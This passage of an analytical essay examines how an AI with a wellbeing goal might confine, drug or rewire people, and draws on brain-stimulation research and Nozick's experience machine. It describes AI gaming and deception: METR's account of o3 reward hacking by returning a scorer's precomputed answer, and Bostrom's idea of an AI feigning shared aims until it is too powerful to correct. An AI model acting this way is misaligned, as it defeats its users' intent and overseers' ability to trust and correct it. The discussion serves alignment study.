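Bostrom attributes these oversights to human thinking, which filters out plans that are far from what people expect. An AI may lack those filters. Danaher's summary adds Yudkowsky's point that getting 90% of a goal right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90% like him. If a goal gives too little weight to boredom, for example, an AI might replay one wonderful experience forever. The comparison overstates the harm of some mistakes. A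 clause that slightly undervalued sport would presumably leave people with less sport but do little other harm.

None of these plans conflicts with a survival mandate, and people with electrodes in their brains would be easier to feed and protect if they stayed in one place.

### The drip, the jars and the Golem Genie

The dopamine drip comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article on moral machines by the psychologist Gary Marcus. In the passage that Loosemore quotes, Marcus says that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in motivation and reward. Marcus compared the computer to a genie that gives people what they asked for instead of what they truly want.

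Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI described a similar outcome in an introduction to the subject, which Loosemore also quotes. A superintelligence programmed to maximise happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a utopia for people as they are now.

In this example, a happiness goal leads to confinement even without a survival mandate. Rewiring people to like living in jars is easier than building a utopia that suits billions of people with different and changing wishes. If the AI also has a survival mandate, the jars score well on that too, as drugged confinement does in the worked ranking.

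Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, developed the comparison with genies into a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie appears and says it will return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it to do. They expect bad results because the genie has both "superpower", which lets it achieve goals by efficient methods that nobody expected, and "literalness", which means that it recognises only precise rules and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

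They then apply this to several accounts of what is good for people. In one example, a machine has the goal of maximising pleasure, defined as the extra brain activity that makes a sensation pleasant. The machine could add the maximum amount of this activity to every sensation people have. It could also rebuild their brains so that a single experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground, produces the maximum.

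A goal of satisfying desires has a similar result, even though Muehlhauser and Helm require that the things people desire actually happen. People's desires are often inconsistent, and some people can get what they want only if others do not. No world can satisfy all these desires, but a machine can change them so that they can all be satisfied, for example by making everyone want only to lie on the ground.

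A goal of minimising suffering is even worse, because a machine could achieve it by painlessly killing everyone. A survival mandate would rule that out, but it would still allow a living population that lies contentedly on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend working on theories of ideal preferences, meaning what people would want under better conditions, such as having more information. A clause based on such a theory could refer to the preferences people have before the AI changes them. The majority clause in Goertzel's list offers similar protection, because it depends on what people would have thought of an action in advance. But people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as education, and the AI would have to distinguish those changes from rewiring.

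### Loosemore's attack

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York, thought that these scenarios contradicted themselves. If a person seriously proposed to rewire everyone to be happy in bottles, he wrote, most people would question that person's sanity. He found it odd to call a machine superintelligent for making the same proposal. His argument has five steps:

1. The AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
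2. An AI this intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
3. It concludes that it should put everyone on the drip. Its programmers protest that this conflicts with their intentions and must be the result of a design error.
4. It goes ahead anyway, so it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
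5. No coherent system can know that its reasoning is fallible and also act on that doctrine.

Loosemore concluded that an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable would not carry out the plan. It would more likely notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself to remove it. He denied attributing human morals to a machine and said he was asking only for logical consistency.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm use it for the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and they propose the term "machine superoptimizer" to avoid implying that such a machine would be modest or honest. Loosemore called a similar definition by other researchers a sleight of hand, because it lets people call a machine intelligent even if it behaves absurdly. He may be right about ordinary usage, but a machine that was very good at achieving goals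 would be just as dangerous if people didn't call it intelligent.

Loosemore also defended "checking code", a part of the AI's program that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI instructed to consult its programmers first would rewire their brains before doing so.

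An AI instructed to get approval before acting, rather than to maximise approval, would need approval before rewiring anybody. This check would still depend on how the AI describes its plans. The programmers might approve "a treatment that ends human misery" without realising that it involves a dopamine drip.

His other argument was about how engineers build minds. The scenarios assume what he called a Canonical Logical AI, which stores its knowledge as explicit statements and maximises a number calculated from its goals. He preferred systems in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single constraint decides what the system does. A plan to put people on a dopamine drip would conflict with most of what such a system had learned about people, and those conflicts could together outweigh an instruction to make them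 happy. Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion humans already had minds of the other kind. Humans are an awkward example, though, because they often understand what other people want and do something else.

### Knowing and caring

The main reply to Loosemore is Bostrom's point that an AI can know what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader applied this point to Loosemore's argument. The AI would listen to the protests and learn that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but it would not stop, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

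If this is correct, the AI can ignore the protest without believing itself infallible. It might be quite unsure whether the drip will make people feel good without shortening their lives, and it would change the plan if it found evidence that the drip won't. But the programmers' complaint is only evidence about what they wanted, which the goal doesn't mention. People who use contraception are in a similar position. They may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but this gives them no reason to have more children.

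Understanding what its programmers meant could even make the AI more dangerous. In a passage that IEET quotes, Bostrom suggested that an AI with a faulty goal would want this understanding so that it could pretend to share their aims until it was too powerful for them to correct. Danaher warned that this idea makes it much harder to learn the truth about an AI. If good behaviour might always be a pretence, no amount of it can provide much reassurance.

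Loosemore's argument is much stronger against an AI whose goal refers to its makers' intentions. If the goal is to do what the programmers meant by "happy", their protest is direct evidence that the drip is wrong, and an AI that dismissed it would be reasoning badly. But developers would have to give the AI this goal early, because by the time it is intelligent enough to work out what they meant, it may already be pursuing something else, which would give it a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky added, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that programmers can also make mistakes when they write an instruction to do what they mean.

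### Petersen on learned goals

In his reply, Bostrom assumes that the AI already has a definite goal and that working out what people meant is a separate matter. Petersen (2016) questioned this separation in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Bostrom accepts that programmers cannot fully define happiness in code, so an AI with a complex goal would have to learn what the goal is. Petersen argued that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that this reasoning can include ethical considerations.

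Even an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has to work out whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long. It also has to work out whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the AI has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If only usable paperclips count, the AI is much less threatening.

An AI may not be able to learn a final goal at all. Learning requires some standard of correctness. If the AI corrects its goal to meet a further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen called this Hume's dilemma. He proposed coherence as the standard. The AI looks for an interpretation of its goal that fits with its other beliefs and aims, all of which it can revise. He thought people do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and cheer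 over money, his basic values change, and most readers think he has learned something.

The argument has some force for a wellbeing clause. An AI trying to work out what "happy" requires would find that most people reject the idea of the drip and that they pity a person who spends a whole life in a drugged stupor. These facts are evidence against an interpretation that recommends electrodes.

But an AI can be coherent and still pursue something terrible. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. An AI that values only pleasant sensations could be just as coherent. Petersen's argument also applies only to goals that are too complex to write down. If developers define wellbeing as a certain level of activity in one brain region, the AI has little left to interpret. For an AI that learns its goals, a vague clause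 about flourishing may therefore be safer than a precise one about pleasure.

### Language models and reward hacking

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about smiley faces, no machine could hold a sensible conversation about happiness. By 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could do so easily. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether this weakened the case that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had made.

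Barnett's argument against them concerned what he called the value identification problem, which is to obtain a function that tells people how good any outcome is. He did not accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. He acknowledged that an AI that merely understands human values does not solve the problem, because it might lie or say nothing. But GPT-4 answers when asked, and he thought its judgements were close to an ordinary person's. Yudkowsky had expected the problem to be hard mainly because human values are complex.

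Yudkowsky's own writing is compatible with both sides. He returned to the smiley faces in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), describing an AI that learns its values from examples of smiling people that its makers have labelled as good. It behaves well at first but later covers the universe with tiny molecular smileys. This AI learns the wrong values from its examples, which is the kind of failure Barnett thought less likely after GPT-4. But Yudkowsky also wrote that raw cognitive power does not in itself prevent the outcome, and GPT-4 does not refute that.

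Hibbard's prediction that capable machines would classify such cases as people do has held up well. A current language model can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person and why most people would object to the drip. So a developer could write a wellbeing clause in plain English and expect an AI to understand it, which few people could have promised in 2006.

Barnett's critics replied that the more powerful a system is, the more accurate its goal needs to be. An ordinary person's judgement is good enough to compare two familiar policies, but Goodhart's law applies once an AI searches through millions of strange plans for the highest rating, even if the rater is a language model. Barnett's argument makes it less plausible that nobody can express the goal, but it has much less bearing on whether a powerful AI would pursue it.

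Existing models provide some evidence on this last question. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models had cheated on its programming and research tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it instead of computing its own. METR also asked o3 whether the user had intended this kind of cheating, and it answered no ten times out of ten.

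This is strong evidence for the central point in the reply to Loosemore, that a system can describe a user's intention correctly and still act against it. It also counts against his hope that designs with many weak constraints would avoid the problem. Language models resemble those designs much more than they resemble his logical AI, since their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that mean little individually. Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than putting humanity on a dopamine drip, which o3 had no power to do.

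The cause is probably different from the one in the Golem Genie story. The genie follows a badly worded instruction to the letter, whereas developers train models like o3 partly by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, which also rewards any cheating the tests miss. Better wording would not remove a habit learned this way. An AI could understand every word of a wellbeing clause and still have learned, from thousands of rewarded attempts, to produce whatever its developers measure.

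METR's result still leaves a use for Loosemore's checking code. Since o3 answered afterwards that cheating was against the user's wishes, developers could ask a model the same question before it acts and block any plan it says is unwanted. The check would work only if the model answered honestly, and rewarding the model for getting its plans approved would give it an incentive to answer dishonestly.

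## What drugs and brain stimulation do to people

The dopamine drip and the bliss loop are thought experiments, but researchers have been stimulating the reward circuits of animals and people since the early 1950s. They have found that an electrode can make a person press a button for hours, and that one can make a person feel very happy. The first effect often occurs without the second, so it matters which one a wellbeing clause counts.

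### Rats and Heath's patients

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds gave quarter-second bursts of current to a rat with an electrode in its brain. He noticed that it kept returning to the spot in the open test area where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to a Macmillan textbook, some rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves up to 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest. Hungry rats often ignored food in favour of the lever, and Olds soon called the stimulated brain sites "pleasure centres".

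Physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans had already begun putting electrodes into people's brains. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) counts about 100 patients over three decades. The psychiatrist Robert Heath led the work, and most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He first hoped to treat schizophrenia by stimulating the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that these patients felt pleasure but their schizophrenia did not respond well, and that infections, seizures and other complications were common at first.

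Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes how Heath gave him a push-button device connected to several sites in his brain. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period, an average of once every nine seconds, and 900 and 1,500 times on other occasions. He protested whenever Heath took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, but did not quote him saying the stimulation was pleasant.

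This work had serious ethical failings. B-19, a gay man, was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and Heath was trying to make him heterosexual. Heath paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19 while Heath stimulated his brain, then declared the treatment a success. A later review of the work doubted this. In another experiment, published in 1963, Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button, then varied which of his electrodes each one activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

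These failings also weaken the evidence. A prisoner who depends on the experimenter for access to the button has reason to report what the experimenter hopes to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

Heath himself published evidence that people can press a button without enjoying the result. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. *Physical Control of the Mind*, a 1969 book by the brain-implant researcher José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks. The button he used most, a septal one, made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient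 and anxious.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach explain such cases by separating two parts of reward. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives, and "wanting" is the motivation to get it. The two usually go together, but an experimenter can produce one without the other. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) believe the so-called pleasure electrodes mostly produced wanting in both rats and people.

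Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated a brain area that rats readily work to have stimulated. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but their faces showed no extra liking for sugar. If anything, they reacted to it as though it tasted worse.

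Dopamine mainly drives wanting rather than pleasure. Rats that have lost about 99% of the dopamine in the relevant circuits still like sweetness as much as normal rats do. People with Parkinson's disease, who also have too little dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as anyone else. Extra dopamine doesn't reliably add pleasure either. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine develop compulsions to gamble or shop, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

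A literal dopamine drip would therefore be a poor way to make people happy. Hospitals give dopamine intravenously to raise dangerously low blood pressure, and very little of it reaches the brain. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with levodopa because it does reach the brain, which converts it into dopamine. But even surges of dopamine from levodopa have not raised people's ratings of pleasure.

This is a problem with Marcus's choice of chemical, not his argument, because other drugs do feel good. Heroin acts on the brain's opioid system, which is much more closely involved in liking than dopamine is. Cocaine raises dopamine and causes euphoria, possibly because it also triggers the release of the brain's own opioids, or because people mistake strong wanting for pleasure. With repeated use, people may want a drug more but like it less.

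Producing liking directly is harder. Berridge and Kringelbach describe "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. Injecting an opioid drug into the hotspot of the nucleus accumbens, a structure at the base of the forebrain, can double a rat's liking reactions to sugar. Injecting the same drug towards the back of that structure cuts them to half the normal level. The hotspots also have to act together, so suppressing one can cancel the boost from another. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge calls the liking circuit small and fragile compared with the robust circuit for wanting.

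The map is still incomplete. In 2026, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* added another site. These experiments show that a drug can intensify an existing pleasure, such as the taste of sugar, but not that anyone can produce lasting bliss in an animal that has nothing to enjoy.

### The patient who asked for more

The best-known test in a person happened during a routine adjustment of a patient's brain implant. Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, Germany, described it with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in 2012, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it in detail. The patient was a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He was being treated with deep brain stimulation, in which a battery under the skin sends current to implanted electrodes, in his case in the nucleus accumbens. The battery needed replacing, so Synofzik tested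 a range of voltages and asked the man to rate himself from 1 to 10 at each.

| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an almost uncontrollable ecstasy. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which brought his happiness and anxiety to roughly normal levels and didn't drain the $5,000 battery too quickly.

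The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the following weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall, so that good events still feel good. The published article added that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, as patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker either. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

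The article objected to raising someone's happiness this way because of the lack of evidence that healthy or recovered people would benefit, the risk of severe harm and the cost, which Nautilus puts at $70,000 to $120,000 for the device, the operation and the hospital care. It did not argue that the practice is wrong in itself. A powerful AI might make the procedure cheap and safe and gather the missing evidence, and then only the point about natural moods would remain.

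An AI that set the voltage to maximise this patient's ratings would choose 4 volts, where his wellbeing was highest and his anxiety lowest. The doctor chose 3 for reasons the ratings did not capture. The result also counts somewhat against the view that these electrodes produce only wanting, since he described how he felt as well as what he wanted. Part of the change may have been relief, because his severe anxiety disappeared at the same setting. He was also unusual. In a 2008 report by Schlaepfer and colleagues, patients with electrodes in the same structure felt no pleasure from them and usually couldn't tell whether the current was on, though one suddenly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral and went the next day.

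### Later patients

More recent cases confirm that stimulation can change mood within minutes. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man, filmed during testing, who had electrodes to treat his Parkinson's disease. On a questionnaire where lower scores mean a better mood, he scored 51 at the start and 43 after a change to the stimulation on the right side of his brain. When the clinicians switched on one more electrode contact on the left, his score fell to −4. He felt ecstatic, paced about the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. He scored 46 after the clinicians restored his original settings.

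The ecstatic setting scored by far the best on that questionnaire. But the man reported that earlier, at home on similar settings, he had grabbed a waitress in a restaurant and was doing things that he wanted to do but also did not want to do. The clinicians decided against some further tests because he was in significant distress. In another session he could not stop laughing but denied feeling euphoric, so an AI that read his face would have reached a different conclusion from one that asked him.

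Most stimulation does far less than this. *Basal ganglia theta power indexes trait anxiety in people with Parkinson’s disease* found that Parkinson's patients at home rated their happiness at an average of 68.2 with stimulation on and 63.3 with it off. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that two thirds of electrode contacts have no notable effect on mood or smiling.

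Results improve when doctors tailor brain stimulation to the patient. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) describes a patient whose response depended on the site stimulated and her state of mind at the time. Stimulating some sites reduced her anxiety, while stimulating others raised her energy or restored pleasure. Futurism's *Brain Implant Successfully Fights Off Depression, Scientists Say* reports that she recalled a sudden "genuine sense of glee and happiness". Researchers at the University of Minnesota used an optimisation algorithm to tune a depressed man's device while he was at home. His depression was in remission after nine months and still in remission at 30 months. Gizmodo's *Man Experiences Joy for the First Time in Decades* reports that he told his psychiatrist, "I’m not sad, I’m just happy."

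Benefits can last for years in people who respond. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* describes a group of eight depressed patients in which treatment still worked for five 11 years after surgery. But *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that researchers stopped two large trials early because active stimulation did no better than the control condition.

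These long-term results concern relief from depression, not continuous euphoria. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered the treatment, told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the lasting benefit has nothing to do with euphoria. She expected stimulating the reward system to make people demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who stimulates part of that system, replied that he had never seen even mild mania in his patients. Neither had tested whether a person kept at a rating of 10 would still report a 10 a year later.

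### What a clause would reward

A clause that counts choices or cravings would reward compulsion. Nautilus retells a 1986 case of an American woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic pleasure, and she spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, developed an irregular heartbeat and wore an open sore into the finger she used to adjust the current. An AI that measured wellbeing by how often she chose something, or how badly she wanted it, would give those two years a high score. A clause about her desires for her life as a whole might do better, though it was her family who pressed her to get help.

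Requiring consent would block some of this, but changing people's brains can also change their decisions. Meier and DSa (2025), in *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, point out that a person's capacity to decide can vary over time, and list psychosurgery, psychiatric drugs and some kinds of electrical stimulation among the treatments that may affect it. Even if an AI asked people only when they were calm, Synofzik's patient would probably have qualified, because his mood was roughly normal when he asked for more.

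A clause about how good people feel is harder to satisfy. Today's electrodes are imprecise relative to the hotspots, their effects vary between people, and euphoria can come with agitation. However, these are mostly problems of precision. Synofzik raised a patient's rating to 10 in one session by adjusting a device that surgeons had implanted to treat something else. An AI that could map each brain and adjust thousands of sites at once would have far better tools, and nothing in the evidence suggests a limit that would stop it.

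Tolerance might be such a limit, but it would have to be severe. Suppose that drugged people's felt wellbeing eventually falls from 10 to some lower level, W. With the other figures and the weight w as in the worked ranking above, drugged confinement still beats the free society whenever

W > 7 − 4.9/w.

For the free society to draw level, W would have to fall from 10 to 2.1 at a weight of 1, or to 4.55 at a weight of 2.

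An AI may not need brain stimulation to satisfy a clause that only sets a minimum for felt wellbeing. Berridge and Kringelbach cite a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little more than their eyes. Of those who answered, 72% said they were moderately happy and only 7% wished for euthanasia. People who answer such a survey may be happier than those who don't, and these patients had care and someone to help them communicate. Even so, if many people can be content in a body that hardly moves, an AI could probably keep many people above a modest minimum while confining them to a comfortable cell.

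## The experience machine

A person in a comfortable cell still knows it is a cell, which limits how good life there can feel. An AI that controlled everything the person saw, heard and felt could remove that knowledge. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that does this and used it to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside.

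### Nozick's machine

In Nozick's story, neuropsychologists float the user in a tank and stimulate the user's brain through electrodes, so that the user feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users choose their experiences in advance from a large library based on other people's lives. Every two years they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose their experiences for the next two, but while they are in the tank they believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after them.

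Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but he thought someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide" for this reason. Finally, the machine limits people to a man-made reality and cuts them off from anything deeper.

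Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine produces whatever results they would have achieved in the real world. He still found these machines disturbing, because they live people's lives for them. A powerful AI could combine all three, for example by giving a doctor the experience of curing malaria while the AI actually cures it.

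In a second version, published in 1989, users enter for life and forget that they chose to, and friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines. Nozick also described a person who enjoys life very much but is deceived without a machine. Critics only pretend to admire the person's work, the spouse has secret affairs, and the children secretly detest their parent. The person never finds out. Nozick thought few people would wish such a life on their own children.

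### The argument against hedonism

The target is hedonism, and the full argument has five steps:

1. If hedonism is true, how good a life is for someone depends only on its pleasures and pains.
2. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure and less pain than the person's real life.
3. So if hedonism is true, the life in the machine would be better for that person.
4. The life in the machine would not be better for that person.
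5. So hedonism is false.

Most of the debate is about step 4. In *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the literature, Bramble (2016) points out that Nozick never argues for this step. Nozick asks readers what they would choose because imagining the choice makes the step seem obvious. In his view, contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. He does not claim that the machine is bad for people because they don't want it, which would assume a desire theory from the start.

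The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in reality, and the best explanation is that living in reality is good for them. On this reading, the argument is weaker if people refuse the machine out of fear, habit or loyalty to their families.

### Which clauses the machine satisfies

The machine is a harder case for a wellbeing clause than the dopamine drip. Someone on a drip has one feeling and does nothing, so an inspector who asked about friends, work or plans would soon notice that something was wrong. A user of the machine believes they have all of these, and experiences setbacks and surprises if the programme includes them. They would honestly report high wellbeing, even on a long and detailed questionnaire.

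More sophisticated measures of experience don't close the loophole. Nozick observed that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the total were the same. A clause could reward increasing happiness, but the machine could supply that too. Adding autonomy to the measure doesn't help if the AI assesses it by asking people whether they run their own lives, because users of the machine would say they do.

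| What the clause requires | Does a life in the machine meet it? |
|---|---|
| Good reports | Yes, and the reports are sincere |
| Felt wellbeing | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | Yes, although users are judging events that never happened |
| Believing that one's desires are fulfilled | Yes |
| Actual fulfilment of desires | No for people who want real friends or achievements, but yes for those who want only the experience |
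| Goods on an objective list | Pleasure and some knowledge, such as mathematics, but not friendship or achievement in the outside world |

For most people, a clause requiring that desires actually be fulfilled seems the simplest way to exclude the machine, since they want real friends. It doesn't exclude the machine for people who would like to plug in, because a desire theory implies that they would be better off inside. Bramble thinks that even these people would be missing something, and concludes that the case counts against desire theories as well as hedonism. A designer may be content to let volunteers in, but the greater danger is that an AI could increase their number by changing what people want.

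### What people say they would choose

Nozick didn't survey anyone, but Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (about 84%) preferred reality (Weijers 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*).

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused to plug in rejected part of the thought experiment's set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers discount such answers because they don't bear on whether pleasure is all that is good for a person, but the answers matter a great deal if an AI is actually going to build the tanks. Nozick told readers to ignore who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. Under a survival mandate the AI would service them, and people could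 reasonably worry about whether they could rely on it.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. In a 2010 paper he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. The wording, which the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, includes an apology for a mistake, because someone else was supposed to be connected. They could stay, in which case the staff would erase the conversation from their memory, or go back to their real life. Each version went to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

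- Of those who heard nothing about their real life, 54% chose reality.
- Of those whose real life was in a maximum security prison, 13% did.
- Of those who were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

De Brigard explained this by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The prison result is weak evidence for it, because someone who values reality highly might still prefer almost anything to prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, because half the students stayed even though leaving offered both reality and a more pleasant life. When the vignette stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed. Weijers compares this with 71% in a similar test that Basil Smith ran on a broader sample in two countries.

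The bias also appears in everyday choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% swapped when they had the chance. Students deciding whether to stay in De Brigard's machine have more to lose, because everyone they know is in it, and wanting to keep one's family and friends is not obviously irrational.

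To remove status quo bias, Weijers asked about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. About 80 students considered which life would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside everyone else, and just under 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's original version. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) estimated that neutralising the status quo accounted for about 12 percentage points of the increase, or less than a third. Weijers attributed another 12 points to choosing for a stranger and 16 to clearing up other distractions.

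People may value reality despite these results, because Boris would have a far more enjoyable life in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) points out that someone can value reality and still think this much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the case to make both lives equally happy and put it to 81 people online, 73 of whom chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

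The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's own check partly meets this objection, since only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The larger problem is that people give up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it in case reality matters too.

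Relationships may matter more than reality itself. In his 2018 talk, Weijers reported on 140 Americans who considered a permanent place in a machine that was much more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness. They would meet only simulated people there, but 42% said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same description but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. In this group, the share was 68%. In the first survey, people who had recently felt depressed were also more likely to accept, although Weijers had not yet corrected for the many traits he tested.

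People's answers also depend on what the technology does, and they object much less to technology that makes them more capable than to technology that replaces their world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would use the machine but 53% would take an "experience pill", which improves how people feel without changing what they perceive. People who take the pill keep their real friends, though their feelings may no longer fit what happens to them. In a further version, 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning.

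Kelly Inglis (2021) tested a scenario closer to the drip. She asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being on a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that people should try to achieve. The question is about humanity rather than the respondent's own good, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 42% above. But it suggests that people find a varied simulation far more acceptable than pure bliss.

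Philosophers are not clearly better judges. Guido Löhr (2018) found that they answered different versions only slightly more consistently than other people did. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers a yes-or-no question about whether they would enter the machine. The writer Richard Carrier objected that nobody can tell how the respondents understood the case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who don't specialise in the subject have a strong consensus against entering, and textbooks that present the case as a refutation of hedonism may have influenced them. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of people's reluctance to enter to status quo bias and risk aversion. He also cites Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences.

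### Hedonist replies

Some hedonists accept that step 4 seems true and try to explain the impression away. Bramble sets out two such explanations. In one, Matthew Silverstein argued that people's intuitions about wellbeing tend to follow their desires, and that people come to desire contact with reality because this desire usually leads to happiness. Aiming directly at happiness usually works less well, so the desire for happiness weakens. On this account, people reject the machine because of a desire that normally makes them happy but misleads them in the one case where illusion would make them happier.

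Roger Crisp gave an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment became better hunters and won food and status. Their descendants would care about truth and achievement even if neither was good in itself.

Both explanations are plausible, but they cast doubt on other intuitions too. Evolution presumably also gave people their liking for pleasure, so Crisp needs a reason to trust that liking and not the liking for truth. Bramble asks which intuitions about wellbeing we could still trust if we explained them all this way. He also reports that he finds step 4 compelling, although he doubts he has the desires that are supposed to explain its appeal.

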